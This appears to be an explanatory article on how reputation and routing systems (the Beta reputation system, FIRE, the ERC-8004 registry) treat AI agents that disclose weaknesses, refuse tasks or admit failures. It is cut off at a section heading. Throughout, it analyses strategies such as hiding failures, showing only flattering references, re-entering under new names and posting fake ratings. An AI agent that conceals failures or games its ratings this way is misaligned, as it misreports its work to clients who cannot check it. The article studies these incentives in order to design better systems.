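# How reputation and routing systems treat AI agents that disclose their limits

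## Agents that hire other agents, and what an agent can disclose about itself

A software agent is a program that pursues a goal for its owner and makes its own choices in doing so. A multi-agent system consists of many such programs that can ask each other for help. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, call such a system open when agents can join and leave at any time and belong to different owners with different aims. They infer that the agents are probably self-interested and may be unreliable, that no agent can know everything about its surroundings, and that no central authority can control them all.

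An agent that needs help from another agent in an open system often has to hire one it doesn't know. It can rely on what other agents have reported about that agent or on what the agent claims about itself. An agent that says it can't do a task, isn't sure it can, or has just failed at one gives others a reason to hire a different agent. Whether it actually loses work by being candid depends on the rules for choosing and rating agents, and designers have written very different rules.

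In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) had nodes with tasks negotiate with nodes that might be able to carry them out. The nodes were all part of one distributed problem solver, so overselling made little sense. Agents that have different owners and work for money have more reason to oversell. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes markets in which agents advertise capabilities, bid for tasks, buy data, subcontract parts of the work, collect payment and build reputations. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine robot A offering to pay robot B for a job near B. Before accepting, B pays an online agent C for information on whether the price is fair.

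### How a contract review travels from client to rating

Suppose a supplier sends a forty-page contract to a small manufacturer's purchasing agent. The agent can negotiate prices but isn't good at assessing liability clauses, so it looks for another agent to hire to review the contract. The purchasing agent is the *client*, the agents that offer to review contracts are *providers*, and the program that chooses a provider is the *router*. The router may belong to a marketplace, or the client may do the routing itself.

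The client sends the router a description of the job, and the router looks for candidates in a directory, where each provider has an entry about what it does. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, this entry is an "agent card", which Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines as a "self-describing manifest". The provider's side writes the card, which must list skills, meaning behaviours "that the agent is likely to succeed at". It has no field for what the agent does badly, though an owner could mention that in the free-text description. The card can also carry a digital signature, which shows who issued it but not whether its contents are true.

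Next, the router may ask each candidate for a *self-rating*, its estimate of how well it will do on this particular contract. *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a common design in which agents report their confidence and the agent reporting the highest confidence speaks next. *EAIR* (Ma, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), a framework for tracing failures among companies' agents, includes routing "on capability claims and bids" among five families of operation where such systems can go wrong, and lists gaming of those claims as one of the risks.

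Say provider B gets the job. B reads the contract, returns a list of risky clauses and collects its fee. The client then rates B, perhaps four stars out of five, and the rating goes on B's record. A program turns the record into a *reputation score*, a number used to predict how B will perform next time. The next router that considers B can look up this score.

The rating is the weak point in this process. The client hired B because it couldn't judge liability clauses, and it still can't when it rates B. If B missed something, the manufacturer may find out in a dispute two years later, or never. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008) note in *Seller Reputation*, a survey of the economics, that the outcome of hiring an expert can be hard to classify as good or bad even after the transaction. The seller may then be tempted to meet the buyer's expectations, whether or not that is the right outcome. A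 tidy, confident review that misses a clause could easily earn a higher rating than one that ends with "I could not interpret clause 14."

### Trust, reputation and routing

People use "trust" and "reputation" almost interchangeably, and researchers don't fully agree on the terms either. Huynh and colleagues define trust as agent A's subjective estimate of the probability that B will perform a particular action, made before A can watch B do it. Jurca (2007), in *Truthful Reputation Mechanisms for Online Systems*, defines it as the decision to rely on somebody in a risky situation. An agent can think highly of B and still hire someone cheaper, so it helps to use *trust* for one agent's expectation about another and *routing* for the choice of who gets the task.

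*Reputation* is a judgement pooled from many agents. In *Reputation assessment*, Taylor, Barakat and colleagues (2018) distinguish trust, which comes from an agent's own experience, from reputation, which comes from the experiences that others report. If the purchasing agent has hired B twice and both reviews proved sound, it has some trust in B. If ninety other clients have rated B, B has a reputation that an agent with no experience of B can consult. Clients may send their ratings to a central authority that computes the scores, or ask each other directly. Classical models such as the Beta reputation system and FIRE compute scores from ratings of past interactions. ERC-8004, a newer public registry, keeps ratings of agents where anyone can read them.

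B's ability to do the job is separate from all of this. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) reserves the word "trustworthiness" for that inherent quality, which reputation systems try to measure. Truthfully disclosing a weakness doesn't change B's ability, but it may lower B's score.

A score can also be based on the wrong kind of work. Jurca observes that reputation depends on context (a person's reputation as a cook is no guide to how well they sing), yet most online systems keep a single value per participant. B's ninety ratings might all come from apartment leases. Some of the models that Taylor and colleagues review count only ratings from similar past situations, which helps if somebody recorded what those situations were.

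A router can also ignore reputation and pick the cheapest provider or the one with the highest self-rating. An honest provider that gives itself a low rating will lose jobs if the router ranks by self-rating, but the low rating won't hurt it if the router ranks only by past results.

### Four things a provider can disclose

A *disclosure* is any true statement a provider makes about its own weakness. B has several chances to make one during the contract job. These chances differ in who could catch a false statement and how soon.

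Before the job, B can give a *low self-rating*, such as "I am weak on liability clauses under German law." Nobody outside B's own side can check this at that point, unless the router first has B review a test contract with known flaws. After the job, the client could compare the rating with the result, but a low self-rating makes B less likely to get the job. High self-ratings are therefore checked against results far more often than low ones. Even then, one result proves little. A provider that says it will "probably" manage and then fails may have judged its chances well, and it takes a series of tasks to tell.

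B can also make a *refusal* by declining the contract or answering "I don't know" to a question about clause 14. Under the 2002 request protocol from FIPA, a standards body for software agents, an agent may refuse a request, but if it takes the task on, it must later report either failure or completion. The client sees a refusal at once but may not learn why the agent refused. In the Agent2Agent protocol, a task that the provider turns down ends in the state "rejected", and Google Cloud's *REST Resource* uses that label both when the agent can't do the task and when it won't. To find out which was true of B, somebody would have to get it to attempt the task anyway or covertly give it a similar one later. Where a system stores only ratings of finished work, a refusal neither harms nor improves B's record.

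An *admission* comes after the work, as in "I delivered the review, but I skipped the annex." B has told the client where to look, and the client can check the claim immediately by comparing the review with the annex or paying for a second opinion. It is harder to know whether the client would have found the omission if B had said nothing. The *detection probability* is the chance that a hidden failure is discovered and added to the provider's record. When detection is close to certain, B loses little by speaking first. When the client would almost never notice, admitting the failure earns B a bad rating it would otherwise have avoided. A failure message doesn't solve this problem, because the provider has to send it. Agent2Agent's "failed" state means that a task finished with an error, so a review that runs to the end but misses the worst clause will normally show up as "completed".

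Finally, B can give a *circumstance report*, an account of the conditions under which the task went well or badly. Jurca opens with a thousand-year-old example. Khalluf ben Musa, a merchant in Palermo, sold pepper for a partner in Alexandria, Yeshua ben Ismail, and had to explain a poor sale. Khalluf wrote that demand was weak and the price had dropped to 130, so he waited until the ships were nearly ready to sail and then sold for 133. The night before the sailing, new buyers arrived and paid 140 to 142 for Khalluf's own pepper, and he transferred that sale to the partnership. Jurca points out that a merchant in Khalluf's position could have understated the price and pocketed the difference, because neither Yeshua in Alexandria nor a court could check Palermo prices. But other traders in Palermo had seen the same market, and their community passed on information about how partners behaved.

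Some modern equivalents are much easier to check than others. If B says that the scan lacked pages 12 to 15, the client can check the file. If B says that a legal database was down all afternoon, the database's operator would know, and so would any other provider that tried to use it then. Checking a claim that B had too little time requires a log that B does not control. In each case, the useful evidence comes from whoever else was present, and it may not last. A circumstance report can also make a success less impressive ("this went well because the contract was a standard form"), and a provider has little reason to volunteer that.

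### "I could not" and "I did not try"

Reputation can address two problems, which Bar-Isaac and Tadelis illustrate with a company that hires consultants. The company may not know how skilled the consultants are. Or it may have a good idea of their skill but be unable to monitor their work, and fear that they will slack off. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard; plainer names are *hidden ability* and *hidden effort*. For a software agent, effort means whatever costs its owner money, such as a larger model or a second pass through the contract.

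Jurca illustrates hidden ability with George Akerlof's 1970 story about used cars. Buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, so they offer a price that fits the average car. Owners of good cars find the price too low and leave the market. Average quality and price then keep falling until only the worst cars are for sale. Ratings help because buyers can learn who sells what. Reputation in this setting is a belief about a lasting trait, and "I could not" is more information about that trait. A router that sends B fewer German contracts after such an admission is forecasting better, not punishing B. The harm comes when the admission lowers a single overall score and B also loses the leases it handles well.

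Hidden effort is a different problem, in which every provider can do a proper review but may choose not to. Reputation is then an expectation about behaviour, sustained by the threat that a seller that cheats one buyer can lose the others too, provided that word gets round. A provider that admits it did not try is confessing to what the threat is meant to prevent. Excusing B because it was frank would let it routinely skimp and apologise, but punishing it in full would lead it to keep quiet whenever it expects to get away with it. A designer can set a smaller penalty for failures that providers admit than for failures that others discover, but this requires somebody to discover failures.

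Most real markets have both problems at once, as Bar-Isaac and Tadelis acknowledge, and a client who finds a missed clause can't tell whether the provider lacked skill or effort. If the router penalizes lack of skill less than lack of effort, a lazy provider will say it was unable to do the work. If the router mainly scores ability, an incapable provider may prefer to say it was careless. Claiming that pages were missing excuses both lack of skill and lack of effort, so it is the most tempting false excuse.

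The threat also depends on the agent keeping the same identity. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes an agent that weighs the future value of a good reputation against what it can gain now by misbehaving, taking into account how hard it would be to rebuild under a new identity. Software can create identities automatically, so rebuilding may be easy. By Jurca's account, the medieval traders' system declined as communities grew and dishonest merchants found it easier to change identity. Easy identity changes also distort the choices of honest agents. A system that scores agents has to give newcomers a *default score*. If B's admissions have pulled its score below that default, B's owner does better to bring B back under a new name, which discards B's honest record.

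### What "incentive-compatible" means

A rule is *incentive-compatible* when telling the truth is each agent's own best choice, given stated assumptions. For example:

- A router pays ten dollars for every review, so a provider that knows it will get the contract wrong accepts anyway.
- If the router pays ten dollars for a correct review and charges five for a wrong one, the same provider does better to refuse.

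Jurca uses the term mostly for clients, with rewards set so that honest feedback earns them more than lying by at least some margin. The same test works for what providers say about themselves. Jurca takes seriously the problem that, in many such schemes, honesty is the best choice only as long as the others are honest too, and a group that agrees on the same lie may earn more.

The ten-dollar rule assumes that the provider knows its own limits, that its owner cares about the money, and that the router can tell a correct review from a wrong one. The last assumption is a strong one, since the client hired a reviewer because it couldn't judge the contract itself.

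## Scores built only from outcomes in the Beta reputation system and FIRE

When the Beta reputation system and FIRE compute a provider's score from clients' ratings, they ignore the provider's own statements. In *A Reputation-based Framework for Honest Provenance Reporting*, Barakat, Taylor and colleagues (2021) object that established models look only at the final outcome of a service and leave out circumstances such as a flood that delayed a delivery. They use FIRE as the baseline for their own alternative. Under either model, a disclosure can change a score only by changing clients' ratings, and an admission of failure usually lowers them.

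### How the Beta system turns ratings into a score

Suppose a provider has done eight jobs, seven well and one badly. Eight jobs are too few to show what its true success rate is. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, represent the uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, given the record. The curve is flat for a provider with no record. Good outcomes shift it towards 1, bad outcomes shift it towards 0, and it narrows as the record grows. The score is the mean of the curve. For r good and s bad outcomes, that is:

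(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

The formula works as if every provider began with one success and one failure. Seven good jobs and one bad one therefore give 8/10 = 0.80 rather than 7/8, and a newcomer gets the default score of 1/2.

A client can split its rating between good and bad, giving 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s for work that was partly satisfactory, and it can give an expensive job more weight than a cheap one. A rating of zero for both r and s has the same effect as no rating. A central office adds up everyone's r and s, and it can give less weight to ratings from disreputable clients.

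If provider B admits that it skipped the annex of a contract, the client decides how this affects B's score. A client that appreciates the warning might give 0.7 to r and 0.3 to s, while another might give B a full bad mark, and nothing in the formula favours the more lenient rating.

Old ratings can mislead if a provider has changed, so Jøsang and Ismail add a forgetting factor λ between 0 and 1. Before adding each new rating, the office multiplies the running totals of r and s by λ. With λ = 0.9, a failure counts in full when the client reports it and about a tenth as much after 22 more ratings. Forgetting also limits the score. With λ = 0.9 and one unit of weight per job, r can't exceed 10 however many good ratings a provider gets, so the score can't exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. With λ = 0, only the latest rating counts and the highest possible score is 2/3.

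This fading follows the order in which ratings arrive. A failure that B admits today starts to fade with the next job, while one that a client discovers in two years enters at full weight then. *Reputation in Multi Agent Systems and the Incentives to Provide Feedback* (Heitz and König, 2009) describes a variant in which ratings fade with elapsed time instead. A provider with a bad record can then stop working, and its score will rise back towards the default of 1/2. Taylor and colleagues also point out that recency isn't always a good guide to relevance. A two-year-old admission about German liability law may be the most useful thing on B's record for a client with a German contract.

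### FIRE's four sources

Huynh and colleagues designed FIRE for systems in which agents may not trust any central office, so each client works out its own scores. After a job, the client rates the provider from −1 to +1 on a particular term, such as quality or honesty. To judge a provider on a term, it takes a weighted mean of the ratings it can find, with more weight on recent ones. FIRE draws on four sources:

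- *Interaction trust* comes from the client's own past jobs with the provider.
- *Role-based trust* comes from rules that the client's owner writes, for example that agents belonging to the same owner will be completely honest with each other.
- *Witness reputation* comes from other clients' ratings. The client asks agents it knows, and they either answer or refer it to agents who might.
- *Certified reputation* comes from references that the provider has collected from its own former clients.

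Each source yields a trust value and a reliability value, both between 0 and 1. Reliability rises with the number and recency of the ratings and falls when they vary widely. The overall score is a mean of the four trust values, weighted by reliability and by how much the client's owner cares about each source.

The separate term for honesty could help candid providers. If B admits to skipping the annex, the client could give it −1 for quality and +1 for honesty, which a single Beta score can't express. But a provider whose failure goes undetected because it hides it will probably receive +1 for both. B gains from its honesty rating only if later clients look at that term and some of its rivals get caught.

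### References that the provider chooses

Certified reputation works like references in a job application. After each job, agent B asks the client for a signed rating and decides whether to keep it. When a new client shows interest, B hands over ratings it has kept. The signatures prevent B from altering them.

*Certified Reputation* (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2006) presents references as a way to trust a stranger quickly, without waiting for direct experience or relying on witnesses to volunteer theirs. In a simulated society of 100 providers and 500 clients, clients relying on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well. Even then they did worse than clients using references had done after five. The simulated agents always exchanged true ratings, an assumption that Huynh and colleagues call unrealistic for an open system.

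Even true ratings give a misleading picture if the provider selects them. Huynh and colleagues expect a rational provider to present only its best references, so they warn that certified reputation probably overestimates performance. Suppose B has 100 signed ratings of equal age, 80 of them at +1 and 20 at −1. Its certified trust value is +0.6 if it shows them all, but +1 if it shows only ten of the positive ones.

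The reliability measure makes this worse. The part that falls when ratings disagree is 0.68 for the full set and 1, the maximum, for the ten selected references. The other part rises with the number of ratings, which helps B, but it levels off as ratings accumulate. With enough references on both sides, the client would have more confidence in the flattering selection than in the complete record.

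Because B selects its own references, it can also admit a failure with little harm to its reputation. It can tell the client about the annex, receive a −1 and leave that reference out of its collection. The current client learns the truth, but the next client doesn't see the rating. FIRE's only check on this is witness reputation, which works if the new client happens to find some of the 20 dissatisfied clients.

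### One hundred jobs under four policies

The Beta score makes it easy to compare candid and secretive providers. Suppose a provider receives 100 job offers and would succeed on 80 of them. If it hides a failure, the client notices with probability 0.4 and otherwise gives a good rating. If it admits a failure, the client gives a full bad rating. Assume also that ratings don't fade over time.

| What the provider does | Good ratings | Bad ratings | Score |
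|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts all jobs and admits every failure | 80 | 20 | 81/102 = 0.79 |
| Attempts all jobs and hides every failure | 92 | 8 | 93/102 = 0.91 |
| Refuses 15 of the 20 bad jobs and admits 5 failures; the system ignores refusals | 80 | 5 | 81/87 = 0.93 |
| The same, but the system counts refusals as failures | 80 | 20 | 81/102 = 0.79 |

The first two providers do identical work, but the second scores higher because twelve clients gave good ratings for jobs that had failed. A router that ranks by score will send the second provider more work, and clients will expect it to fail about one job in eleven, although it fails one in five.

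The detection probability can be 0.4 even if clients aren't especially inattentive, because they have to report a failure as well as notice it. Heitz and König argue that self-interested agents have little reason to give any feedback. A client that warns others about a bad provider helps its own competitors and has to spend effort writing the report. If clients notice half of the hidden failures and report four fifths of those, the detection probability is 0.4.

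Refusing gives the provider the highest score when the system ignores refusals, and it spares clients 15 failed jobs. But the provider gives up 15 fees, and its score rises only if it knows which jobs are beyond it. If it refused 15 jobs at random, it would lose about twelve successes along with three failures and score 69/87, or 0.79 again.

There is a reasonable case for counting refusals, since a client that gets turned down has to search again, and a provider could keep its score high by accepting only trivial jobs. But counting each refusal as a full failure is far too harsh. Refusing would then leave the provider with the same score as failing openly, without the fee, so it would do better to take the job and hide the result. Even a small mark can be too much. In this example, the provider that refuses scores lower than the one that hides everything if each refusal counts for more than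 about 0.12 of a failure.

### When admitting a failure pays

A provider that has already failed can admit it or keep quiet. Let L be the future profit it loses when a failure goes on its record. A system might forgive some share b of that loss when the provider reports the failure itself, so admission costs L(1 − b). Concealment costs nothing if it works. With detection probability d it doesn't, and then the provider loses L plus any extra penalty F for having hidden the failure. A provider that cares only about profit will admit if:

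L(1 − b) ≤ d(L + F)

Beta and FIRE have neither forgiveness nor an extra penalty, so b and F are both zero and the condition becomes L ≤ dL. A provider with any reputation to lose therefore admits only if detection is certain. The value of that reputation doesn't matter, because a larger L increases the loss from admitting and the expected loss from being caught in the same proportion.

With L = 10 and d = 0.4, admission costs 10 and concealment costs 4 on average. A designer can close this gap from either side:

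- With no forgiveness, the penalty has to be at least 15, because 0.4 × (10 + 15) = 10.
- With no penalty, the system has to forgive at least 60% of the loss, because 10 × (1 − 0.6) = 4.

The two also combine. Forgiving 40% and adding a penalty of 5 makes both sides equal to 6.

These figures become extreme when failures are hard to detect, as they often are in contract review. At d = 0.05, a penalty alone would have to be 190, or 19 times the ordinary reputation loss. Forgiveness alone would have to cancel 95% of that loss, so a client could barely tell an admitted failure from a success by the score.

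### Forgiveness and effort

Forgiveness reduces the penalty for failure, which weakens the provider's reason to avoid it. Suppose a second pass through each contract costs the provider 1 and cuts its chance of failure from 20% to 5%. If a failure costs 10, the second pass saves 1.5 on average, so it is worth doing. If the system forgives 60% of that loss, a failure costs 4 and the second pass saves only 0.6, so the provider skips it.

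Forgiveness is not responsible for all of this, because the provider was already skipping the second pass under the plain score. It planned to hide its failures and lose an average of 4 on each. Forgiving exactly 60% gets the failures reported without reducing effort any further. Forgiving 80% would reduce the loss per failure to 2, and the provider would then also drop some precautions that it used to take.

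The penalty of 15 seems better, since it gets the provider to admit its failures and do the second pass. Its weakness is that a provider may not know it has failed. If B overlooked clause 14, it has nothing to admit, and a client that finds the mistake can't easily tell whether B overlooked it or covered it up. The penalty then falls on honest mistakes, most often those of candid providers who are poor at recognizing their own failures. A designer who doubts that providers know when they have failed has reason to prefer a smaller penalty and some forgiveness, even though providers would then make somewhat less effort.

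Hazard and Singh (2009), in *Reputation Dynamics and Convergence*, examined whether a Beta score gives a self-interested agent any reason to make an effort. In their model, an agent with ten past ratings repeatedly decides whether to do its partner a favour at some loss to itself, and the benefit it receives in return depends on its score. When that benefit was proportional to the score, agents did no favours and let their reputations fall.

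As a rough example, suppose a favour costs an agent 10 and is worth 18 to the recipient. One more good rating in place of a bad one raises the agent's score by about a twelfth, which adds 1.5 to what it gets back in the next exchange. Even an agent that values each round at 80% of the one before would gain less than 7.5 in total, which is below the favour's cost. Hazard and Singh got better behaviour with a payoff curve that rose steeply at low scores and flattened out at high ones. Whether the Beta formula encourages effort can therefore depend on how much clients in a given market will pay for a better score.

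### Building up a score in order to spend it

A seller can use a good score to attempt fraud. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making honest sales beforehand. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, analysed a patient version of this fraud. Their con man behaves well until its trust value reaches a target T, cheats once, behaves well until it is back at T, and cheats again. They proved that under a Beta score it needs T/(1 − T) good jobs to make up for each bad one, which is four at a target of 0.8 and 19 at 0.95. This number never grows, so the con man can continue indefinitely, and it doesn't need to know how the client has set up the model. FIRE's direct-experience component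 has the same weakness, but there the con man needs to know how fast ratings fade. In one setting they tested, it takes six good jobs to get back to a trust value of 0.8.

Under the same formula, a provider with a score of 0.8 needs four successful jobs to regain that score after admitting a failure, while one with a score of 0.95 needs 19. The best providers, whose occasional failures would surprise clients most, therefore need the most jobs to recover from admitting one.

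Salehi-Abari and White propose a remedy called AER, under which each failure makes later successes count for less and later failures count for more. A provider can still recover, but recovery takes longer each time, and they proved that the con man can't keep repeating its cycle. But an honest provider that fails on one job in five can leave the same record as a con man that cheats on every fifth. AER would also slow the honest provider's recovery after each failure it admits, giving it a growing reason to stop admitting them.

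### Coming back under a new name

Jøsang and Ismail assumed that no agent can change its identity. Kerr and Cohen (2009), in *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, dropped that assumption in a simulated marketplace with 100 buyers and 750 sellers. A third of the sellers were honest, a third cheated at random half the time, and a third followed a deliberate plan. Buyers discovered every fraud after 14 days and always reported it truthfully.

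The Beta score worked against sellers that cheated at random, which earned 63% of what honest sellers earned. The planners did much better with *re-entry*, also called whitewashing (Such, 2013, *Attacks and vulnerabilities of trust and reputation models*). They opened an account, took payment without delivering, abandoned the account and opened another. Under the Beta score they made 57% of an honest seller's sales but 229% of its profit, because an honest seller kept only a quarter of the price after costs and the cheaters kept all of it. They also advertised every product, including ones they couldn't supply, which made honest sellers harder to find.

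Sellers in this market gained from concealment even though detection was certain, because the bad ratings went to names they had already abandoned. By the condition above, they should have gained nothing. Other strategies also beat the Beta score. Sellers that were honest on small sales and cheated on large ones made 126% of the honest profit, and sellers that offered the same goods through many accounts made 307% without cheating anyone. But sellers that behaved well for 45 days and then cheated for 15 made only 59%, apparently because buyers had by then found honest sellers they preferred.

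FIRE was not among the five systems Kerr and Cohen attacked, but it also gives newcomers a chance to be chosen. In the simulation by Huynh and colleagues, clients sometimes picked an unrated provider at random to learn about it.

Under Beta, any provider with more failures than successes scores below the default of 1/2, and bad luck can put an honest provider there. A provider that succeeds on 80% of its jobs has about a one in ten chance of failing at least two of its first three. If it admits those failures, its owner could raise its score at once by registering it again as a new provider. A longer honest record removes this incentive, since an 80% provider with 100 ratings scores far above 1/2 and would lose that score by registering again.

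SPORAS, an older centralised model that Huynh and colleagues review, removes the advantage by starting every newcomer at the lowest possible score. They note that this penalises genuine newcomers and may discourage them from joining. The rule also leaves providers at the bottom with no score to lose, whether they admit a failure or hide it.

Easily replaced names also limit how far a penalty can push providers to admit failures. If switching to a new name costs a provider 12 in lost business, it will never lose more than 12 over a concealed failure, however large the official penalty. With L = 10 and d = 0.4, hiding a failure then costs at most 4.8 on average, so admitting it is worthwhile only if the system forgives at least 52% of the loss.

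## A public registry of agent ratings (ERC-8004)

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for publishing agents' identities and ratings on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, which are shared ledgers that many computers keep and no single party can edit. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it so that agents from different organisations could find and assess each other without having dealt before. It went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. Anyone can read every rating, so a client doesn't need a central office like the Beta system's or helpful witnesses like FIRE's.

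The designers changed the rules between the first draft and the launch. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the current rules and measure how people used the registry on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains until 13 May 2026.

### Three registries and no official score

The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a token that shows who owns it. The token links to a registration file with the agent's name, a description and the addresses where clients can reach it.

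The *reputation registry* holds the ratings. A rating is a number from −10³⁸ to 10³⁸, with up to two tags that name what it measures, such as "uptime" or "successRate". The rater can also link to a file with details of the task and proof of payment. Anyone can rate an agent, even without having hired it, except its owner and the operators the owner has authorised. Raters can later revoke a rating, which marks it as revoked but doesn't delete it.

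The *validation registry* is for checks by third parties. In an earlier version of the Ethereum standard, an agent's owner or operator asks a named validator to examine a piece of work, and the validator responds with a score from 0 to 100. Xiong and colleagues found no working copy of the registry on the three blockchains, and *AI Agents in the Ethereum Ecosystem (ERC-8004)* (Lehmann, 2026) lists it as still in development.

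De Rossi and colleagues left scoring to outside services, partly to keep storage costs down and partly so that services could compete by offering better methods. The reputation registry offers only a plain average, and the requester must name the raters to include. Two routers can therefore get different scores from the same record. If everyone's ratings are included, a single extreme rating can distort the average. Xiong and colleagues calculate that the most-rated agent, with 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, would fall to zero after one rating of about −155,000.

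### Where each disclosure could go

A provider can't give its own agent a low rating, because the ban on self-rating covers low ratings as well as high ones. The provider can get around the ban with a new account, but an honest low rating would then look like a stranger's complaint.

The registration file is a more natural place for a stated weakness. It has fields for services, payment support and the kinds of trust an agent supports, but none for known limits. It can link to the provider's Agent2Agent card, which has no such field either. An owner could state a weakness in the free-text description, which under ERC-8004 may cover what the agent does, how it works, its pricing and how to interact with it. The identity registry also accepts custom entries, so an owner could add one called "knownLimits", but routers wouldn't be set up to look for it.

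Most owners put little thought into the description. Xiong and colleagues found usable descriptions for 98,702 agents, or 57% of those registered, but only 14,530 different texts among them. The same sentence advertising a trading agent appeared for 49,187 agents. A provider that wrote "weak on liability clauses under German law" would stand out to a person reading the file, but a router that only matches skills to tasks would miss the disclosure.

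None of the registries has an entry for a refusal. If provider B turns down a contract through Agent2Agent, the "rejected" state appears only in its exchange with the client. Under the first draft of ERC-8004, a provider authorised a client to rate it when it accepted a task, so a client it had turned down couldn't rate it. The current rules don't require authorisation, so a client that B refused can give B a zero, and so can a competitor that never contacted B. Anyone who publishes a "successRate" for B can also choose whether to count refusals as failures, since the standard doesn't define the tag. In the earlier example of 100 jobs, counting them as failures lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.79.

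Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a settled payment or a confirmed task. A client that B had turned down would usually have neither, so this rule would also protect providers that refuse work they can't do.

B can make an admission in a response to a rating. Anyone can attach a response, and Ethereum's text gives the example of an agent showing that it paid a refund. But until somebody rates the job, the registry has no place for the admission. The response also leaves the average unchanged, so a zero for a skipped annex lowers B's average by the same amount whether B admits skipping it or disputes the rating.

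The best outcome for B is that the client accepts a refund and revokes the rating. Revoked ratings stay visible but no longer count toward the average, so the client can in effect undo all the harm to B's average, though nothing obliges it to. By May 2026, owners had replied to ratings for 8.5% of the agents on Base and for almost none on the other two blockchains. These figures don't separate admissions from rebuttals.

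In *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread on the Ethereum Magicians forum, one developer argued that agents need a standard way to report failures on the blockchain, as ships report collisions. An agent could file such a report without waiting for a client's rating. B could also use the validation registry to disclose its failure, by asking a validator to examine the failed review. The resulting low mark would be more credible than B's own word, but B would have to make an effort to create evidence against itself. Since only the provider's side can request a check, validators will probably see mostly good work, for the same reason that FIRE's clients see mostly good references.

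A *circumstance report* can go in a response too. If a legal database was down while B worked, B can link to its log. Anyone may respond, so the database's operator or another affected provider could confirm the outage under the same rating. The blockchain records when each of them responded, so B can't backdate an excuse. The timestamp doesn't prove that the excuse is true, and a router has to open the linked file to find the excuse.

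### Selling an agent along with its record

The ratings are attached to the agent's number, which the owner can transfer. If B's owner sells it, the buyer gets B's ninety ratings and the record of every failure B has admitted. The buyer can then run a different model under B's name. Another developer in *ERC-8004* objected that an agent isn't guaranteed to produce the same results after a sale or trade.

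An old admission may therefore describe a model that is no longer in use. The admission also lowers the price of B's identity, which gives an owner who might sell it another reason not to disclose failures.

Buying an identity can be better for a provider than re-entering under a new name, which only restores the default score. *Tempting the Agent* separates the level of a reputation from its depth, meaning how much evidence supports it, and assumes that clients care about both. A provider that keeps a damaged name loses some of the level but retains the depth, while a new name resets both. A provider that has admitted many failures could avoid either loss by buying someone else's long, clean record.

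So far, there is more evidence that identities are transferred than that reputations are traded. An account that Xiong and colleagues link to the platform Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. This looks like a platform registering agents for its users, not a sale of used records.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes tying an agent's identity to its operator, model or software version, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour. A router could then give less weight to an admission about a model that the owner has since replaced, and it would detect if a good record had passed to a new operator.

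Admissions also don't carry over from one blockchain to another. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* describes an agent that TAP's developer runs on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each. Nothing on any blockchain proves that the three identities belong to the same agent. Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores of 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. An owner can send clients to whichever record looks best.

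### Who writes the ratings

Estimates of the registry's size vary with the date and the blockchains covered. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations by mid-May. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 by October. Lehmann's running count is 1,172,447, of which only 87,754 have a valid registration file that a program can open. ASPERN's *Where anyone was rated*, a live tracker, showed 2,361,344 in early December.

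Few of these are working agents. In May, between 3% and 15% of registrations, depending on the blockchain, had a valid file that listed at least one service.

Xiong and colleagues counted 155,300 ratings of 34,461 agents. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 addresses had written all 29,444 ratings. ASPERN's December count was 912,753 ratings, and ten addresses wrote 34% of them. Of the 236,855 agents with any rating, 217,906 (92%) had exactly one rater. If a provider with only one rater admits a failure and that rater changes a good mark to a zero, the provider's whole public record is a zero.

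Many ratings aren't about a job the agent did. One of the first on Ethereum, shown in QuickNode's *Feedback #1* (2026), gives an agent 80 with the comment "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." In another shown by QuickNode, the rater gave 83 for "accuracy" after looking at the agent's listing and checking that the agent responded. According to Xiong and colleagues, at least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, by OB-David, found that on Ethereum, ordinary accounts wrote most of the ratings and agents rarely rated each other.

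A few people may also control a large share of the rater accounts. Xiong and colleagues traced which account first sent money to each rater and flagged raters that shared a source. They flagged 73.5% of raters on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base. Strangers could share a source if they used the same service to fund their accounts, but some of the behaviour is hard to explain that way. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards.

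Cheap fake ratings put honest providers at a disadvantage when they admit failures. Suppose a router requires an average rating of 90 and B has exactly that. If B admits a failure and gets a zero, it needs nine perfect ratings to get back to 90. An honest provider has to earn them with nine more jobs, while a dishonest one can post them itself from new accounts for about 2.4 cents in total, at the median fee on Base of $0.0027 per rating. A rival can also give B a false zero for $0.0027, and a router can't easily distinguish it from a zero B received for admitting a failure.

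A router can protect itself by counting only ratings from accounts it trusts, but this can leave many agents with no ratings. When Xiong and colleagues removed ratings from flagged accounts, 15.8% of rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BNB Smart Chain and 86.8% on Base had none left.

Zhang and colleagues try to limit what clients can lose instead of fixing the average rating. In their design, agents extend limited trust to each other, and a client can pay a stranger only through a chain of agents with enough trust available. A negative rating permanently uses up the trust behind that payment, while a positive or neutral one releases it. A client that appreciated an admission could give a neutral rating, and the provider could still receive as much as before.

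### Separate scores for separate kinds of work

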